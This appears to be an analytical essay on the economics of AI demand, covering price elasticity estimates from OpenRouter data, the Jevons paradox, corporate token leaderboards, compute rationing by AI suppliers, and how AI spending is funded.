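Spending falls by more than a third at an elasticity of 0.8 and rises by a quarter at 1.1, so a small error in the elasticity can reverse the forecast. The calculation assumes that the elasticity stays constant over the whole tenfold fall in price, while researchers usually estimate it from much smaller changes.

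Elicitation gains can affect both the price of AI and the strength of demand for it, A. Fine-tuning that lets a small model replace a large one lowers the price, while training that makes a coding agent dependable raises A. With a price elasticity of 0.8, A has to grow only 1.6-fold to keep total spending constant after a tenfold price fall.

Many elicitation gains also change how many tokens a task needs. Suppose a company runs 1,000 tasks of 10,000 tokens each at $10 per million tokens, for a total of $100. A new model reasons at length and uses 100,000 tokens per task, but costs $1 per million. The company still runs 1,000 tasks for $100, but its token use has risen tenfold. An analyst who saw only tokens and prices would calculate an elasticity of 1, although the company hasn't responded to the price.

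Whether a better model counts as a price cut or a shift in demand depends partly on what the analyst measures. If a model's success rate doubles from 40% to 80% at the same price per attempt, the price of a completed task halves. An analyst who counts completed tasks would call this a price cut, while one who counts tokens would call it stronger demand. If no model could do the job before, it can only be described as stronger demand, because the job had no earlier price.

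### The Jevons paradox

In 1865, the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had increased total coal consumption, because they made coal worth using for more purposes. The Jevons paradox occurs when greater efficiency raises the total use of a resource. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) applies the idea to computing power.

Suppose a new method cuts the computing power per task to a tenth, and suppliers pass the full saving on to customers. Total computing power then changes by a factor of 10^(ε − 1), the same as spending in the table. With an elasticity of 0.8, the total falls by 37% instead of the 90% it would fall if the number of tasks stayed the same, so the rebound effect offsets 59% of the saving. With an elasticity of 1.1, the rebound is 129%, above the 100% at which the paradox begins, and total use rises.

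For AI, the Jevons paradox requires people to buy so much more when prices fall that total computing power or spending rises. People often use the term more loosely. *State of AI* finds "some evidence of Jevons Paradox" because developers used far more tokens once some models became very cheap, but people buy more of almost anything when it gets cheaper.

Even a rising total doesn't prove a Jevons paradox, because demand may have grown for other reasons. *The environmental impact of ICT* (2026) reports that the workload of data centres rose by 340% while their energy use rose by only 20% to 70%. Energy per unit of work therefore fell by 61% to 73%. The rise in energy use is a Jevons paradox only if the greater efficiency caused most of the extra work, and much of that work might have come anyway.

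Buyers stop paying for more computing when a better answer is worth less to them than the extra computing costs. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* leaves out this limit when it argues that demand for computing from reasoning models is practically unlimited because more computing keeps improving their answers.

### What the elasticity estimates measure

Several companies, called hosts, often sell access to the same open-weight model at different prices. Demirer and colleagues used these price differences to estimate elasticity from daily OpenRouter data. Because the hosts run the same model, differences in their sales can't come from differences in the model's ability.

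| What the estimate compares | Elasticity |
|---|---|
| All models and hosts on the same day | 0.55 |
| Hosts of the same model | 1.08 |
| Price changes at each host, relative to the model's other hosts that day | 1.11 |

The 0.55 estimate is too low because better models tend to cost more and also attract more use, which hides part of the response to price. Demirer and colleagues prefer an estimate of 1.11, with a 95% interval of about 0.7 to 1.5, so the data can't show whether the elasticity is above 1 even for a single host. OpenRouter's software also chooses the host for some requests, partly by price, so part of the measured response comes from the software rather than from customers.

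An elasticity of 1.11 is too high for the whole market because it counts customers who switch hosts. Suppose two hosts each sell 100 units of the same model. One cuts its price by 10% and sells 11 more units, 9 of which come from the other host. The first host's elasticity is 1.1. But total sales rise only 1%, from 200 units to 202, while the average price falls by about 5%, so the market's elasticity is about 0.2.

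Demirer and colleagues didn't measure the market's elasticity directly, but they conclude that it is well below their estimate and that a short-run Jevons paradox is unlikely. *Tokens Aren't Fungible*, a commentary on their study, says that a price cut leaves revenue unchanged when elasticity is close to 1, but this holds only for a host that cuts its price alone. If all hosts cut their prices together, none wins customers from the others, and their combined revenue falls.

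*State of AI* found a much weaker response to price on the same platform. Models that cost 10% less had only about 0.5% to 0.7% more use, which would be an elasticity of about 0.06. At that rate, a tenfold price fall would raise use by 15% and cut spending by almost 90%. But this is a correlation across different models, with no adjustment for their quality. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, cost 13 times as much per token as Gemini 2.0 Flash and had about 1.5 times as much use, which doesn't mean that Google could increase Gemini's use by raising its price. *State of AI* says that it didn't try to establish causality, so its description of demand as inelastic goes further than its method allows.

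Both estimates also leave out slow responses to price changes. Demirer and colleagues point out that companies take time to decide whether and how to use AI, so years of falling prices may raise use much more than a daily price change does.

*State of AI* predicts that buyers will become more sensitive to price as models become more alike. But *AI Token Futures Market* (2026), a conceptual paper with no estimates of its own, predicts that the price elasticity of total demand will fall as companies build AI into essential products. Both could happen, since a company may switch easily between similar models while its total demand for AI hardly responds to price.

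### Why spending grew anyway

With an elasticity near or below 1, cheaper tokens alone can't explain fast growth in AI spending. Rogelberg (2026), in *Cognition CEO says tech companies got 'carried away' with token leaderboards*, gives the common explanation that AI bills rose because tokens became so cheap that companies bought far more of them, and puts the price fall at 90% since 2023.

The price of a fixed level of ability has fallen even further. Demirer and colleagues found that a model as good as GPT-4 became about 1,000 times cheaper in two years. But most buyers moved to better models, and the average price paid on OpenRouter in 2025 stayed near $1 per million input tokens and between $2 and $4 per million output tokens. *Tokens Aren't Fungible* interprets the same data as an increase, probably due to the Claude 4 models.

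The investment firm Menlo Ventures estimates that business spending on direct access to models rose from $3.5 billion to $8.4 billion over the first half of 2025 (cited in Demirer et al.). If the average price these businesses paid held steady, the whole 2.4-fold increase came from stronger demand.

Anthropic's twelvefold revenue growth in a year also suggests that total spending grows as AI becomes more useful and cheaper. Even if every Claude model had become two-thirds cheaper, as the Opus models did in November 2025, the price elasticity of demand would have to be about 3.3 for price cuts alone to produce that growth. Some of the revenue came from competitors, but most of the rest must come from work that customers previously didn't think was worth giving to a model.

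One reason for stronger demand is that newer agents make better use of extra tokens, as AISI's tests showed. A consultant who helps teams adopt AI expects this to make companies run their agents for longer (theahura, 2026, *Agentics / Tech Things*).

### Do token counts measure demand?

Employees can use up tokens without producing anything useful, and in early 2026 some large companies gave them an incentive to do so. *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* (Munis, 2026) describes a leaderboard called Claudeonomics, which ranked Meta's heaviest users and awarded titles such as "Token Legend". Meta's employees used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, while OpenRouter, which has millions of users, served over 100 trillion in all of 2025.

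The top user's 281 billion tokens would have cost about $1.4 million at the lowest list price for Claude Opus 4.6. The actual bill was probably smaller, since agents reread much of the same text and suppliers discount repeated input. Some employees left agents running for hours to raise their token totals. Fortune (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that Amazon employees also ran trivial tasks to climb a leaderboard.

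Not everyone thinks management made a mistake. theahura, whose friend at Meta had two agents talking to each other all day, argues that executives accepted the waste to overcome resistance to AI. In The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*, a Meta engineer suspects that the company wanted records of real work to train its own coding model. With either motive, the tokens would have some value to Meta even if the employees' output wasn't worth the price.

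Suppliers were paid for these tokens, so spending figures also include the waste. Spending figures are corrected sooner, however, because someone eventually has to approve the bill. Rogelberg reports that Meta and Amazon dropped their leaderboards, although Meta told Munis that the employee who built Claudeonomics removed it voluntarily. Uber used up its annual AI budget in four months, then in June capped spending at $1,500 per employee per month. That still allows $18,000 per employee a year, so Uber apparently considers much of the use worthwhile.

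The end of this practice may be one reason Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter. But its quarterly revenue still rose by $5.4 billion after the leaderboards were gone, which suggests most of the demand didn't depend on them.

Even without such incentives, token counts and revenue can move in opposite directions, as OpenAI's did in October among the businesses Ramp tracks.

### When computing power runs short

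More demand can raise use only if suppliers have spare computing power. AI companies often have to buy capacity before they know how much demand they will have (Axios, *AI's compute wars*, 2026). Dario Amodei has said that buying too much could bankrupt Anthropic. Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026) puts the company's commitments at $542 billion or more, about eight years of revenue at the third-quarter rate.

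Suppose demand doubles at every price while capacity stays fixed. If the supplier raises its price until demand fits the capacity, the price has to rise by a factor of

2^(1/ε)

If demand for computing power doubles at the current price but supply is fixed, the price must rise by a factor of 2.4 to balance them with a price elasticity of 0.8, or 1.9 with an elasticity of 1.1. Spending rises by the same factor, although total use doesn't change. If the supplier keeps its price and limits use instead, spending doesn't change and half of the demand goes unmet. Revenue can therefore overstate growth in use when prices rise and understate growth in demand when suppliers limit use.

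An interviewee in Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* thinks AI companies have so far preferred limits so that everyone gets some access. *The Horrible Economics of AI Are Starting to Come Crashing Down* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that in April 2026, Anthropic stopped letting subscribers run the third-party agent OpenClaw on their flat-rate plans. Anthropic said it was saving capacity for customers of its own products and its developer interface. Tech Brew (2026) reported that limits and outages also drove some business customers to competitors, and Axios' *Anthropic's growing pains mount ahead of OpenAI showdown* (2026) reported that OpenAI courted frustrated developers.

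AI companies continued to ration computing power into late 2026:

- In August, OpenAI restored a five-hour usage cap on some ChatGPT Plus features that it had removed earlier in the summer, according to The AI Downside's *'Brought to You in 5-Hour Increments'* (2026).
- By October, Anthropic was ending large customers' discounts once they reached the usage limit in their contracts, as Parekh (2026), in *AI*, recounts from a report by The Information.
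- In November, Elon Musk suggested that SpaceX was reducing the computing power for its assistant Grok Bot, so users reached their limits sooner. OpenAI offered its Dots assistants only to subscribers paying $100 a month and began sending some of their tasks to a smaller model. Both cases come from Nusca (2026), in *Will compute curtail the personal AI agent push?*

These limits don't prove that customers would pay for more. Subscribers pay nothing extra for another task until they reach the limit, so they may run tasks that are worth little to them. *AI costs spike as subscriptions hit pricing wall* (Morales, 2026) reports that the use allowed by a $200 ChatGPT subscription could cost up to $14,000 at developer prices, and that companies facing higher bills were turning to cheaper Chinese and open models. Musk complained that Grok Bot costs too much relative to its revenue, which is a problem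 of price as much as of scarce chips.

Suppliers can also rent extra capacity at a higher cost. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $5.0 billion in the third quarter on expensive short-term computing, which it buys when demand exceeds its long-term capacity. That was almost 30% of its revenue, and nearly as much as the $5.6 billion it spent on all computing in the previous quarter.

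Chip rental prices also suggest scarcity for most of the year. Between May and November, the price of renting Nvidia's B200 chip without a long contract rose by 28%, according to figures from Silicon Data in TMTPost's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*. Prices for one-year and two-year contracts rose by 22% and 14%, which may mean buyers expected the shortage to ease. It may already be easing, since The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus of servers. The two reports are compatible, because rents can fall for several weeks and still be higher than in May. Spare servers in one place also don't immediately help a company whose models run on other chips or under other contracts.

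### Where the money comes from

AI companies would need nearly $2 trillion in annual revenue by 2029 to justify their spending on data centres, according to a Gartner analyst quoted by Tangermann. That is about 15 times the combined revenue run rate of Anthropic and OpenAI in autumn 2026. Customers can pay for AI out of the extra income it brings them or by spending less on something else.

Wages are the largest budget that AI might replace. Munis quotes Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, as saying that his best engineer spends as much as his salary on tokens and is 5 to 10 times as productive. On those terms, a company with ten engineers who each earn $300,000 would spend $3 million on tokens, in addition to their salaries, to make all of them five times as productive.

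| | Before | Same amount of software | Five times as much software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| Wages | $3.0 million | $0.6 million | $3.0 million |
| AI | None | $0.6 million | $3.0 million |
| Total | $3.0 million | $1.2 million | $6.0 million |

AI suppliers gain revenue in both cases. If the company needs no more software, its total spending falls by $1.8 million and eight engineers lose their jobs. The company's owners or customers gain the $1.8 million, and the engineers may find other productive work, so the economy can still benefit. If the company can sell five times as much software, it keeps everyone and spends more on both wages and AI. The demand for software, not the demand for tokens, determines which case is closer to reality. Bosworth was describing one exceptional engineer, so the typical gain is probably much smaller.

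Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, imagines something closer to the second case, with engineers receiving tokens worth about half their base pay on top of that pay. Nvidia sells the chips that produce the tokens, so Huang has an interest in such budgets. An AI subscription could also replace software that a company used to buy, in which case the AI industry would grow but total software spending might not.

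Some AI spending may bring neither extra income nor savings. In a survey by the consultancy BCG that Rogelberg cites, 42% of workers reported that regular AI use saved them eight hours a week, but half of respondents weren't using that time for other strategic projects. If workers produce nothing more in the time saved and the company employs as many people as before, the AI bill reduces its profits.

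AI may benefit different people from those it harms. A *Position* paper on taxing tokens considers the objection that such a tax would keep the benefits of cheaper AI from spreading across the economy. It replies that governments could wait to impose the tax until AI companies' profits passed a threshold, and that unemployment and inequality are greater risks than higher prices. Neither argument follows from elasticity alone, because wages could rise or fall when AI use grows a lot.

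Investors also pay for part of today's AI use. Forlini describes how Amazon, Google and Microsoft have invested in Anthropic, sell it computing power and buy its models. If a cloud company invests $10 billion in an AI developer that then rents $10 billion of computing from it, the cloud company reports $10 billion in sales even though no outside customer has paid anything.

Investor funding can't explain most of Anthropic's growth. According to Mowshowitz, the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, so it had paid most of its costs with money from customers, though some of those customers were also investors. Nusca cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's latest funding round raised $11 billion instead of the planned $30 billion. If investors stop covering losses on heavily used products, suppliers will have to make them cheaper to run, charge more or limit use.
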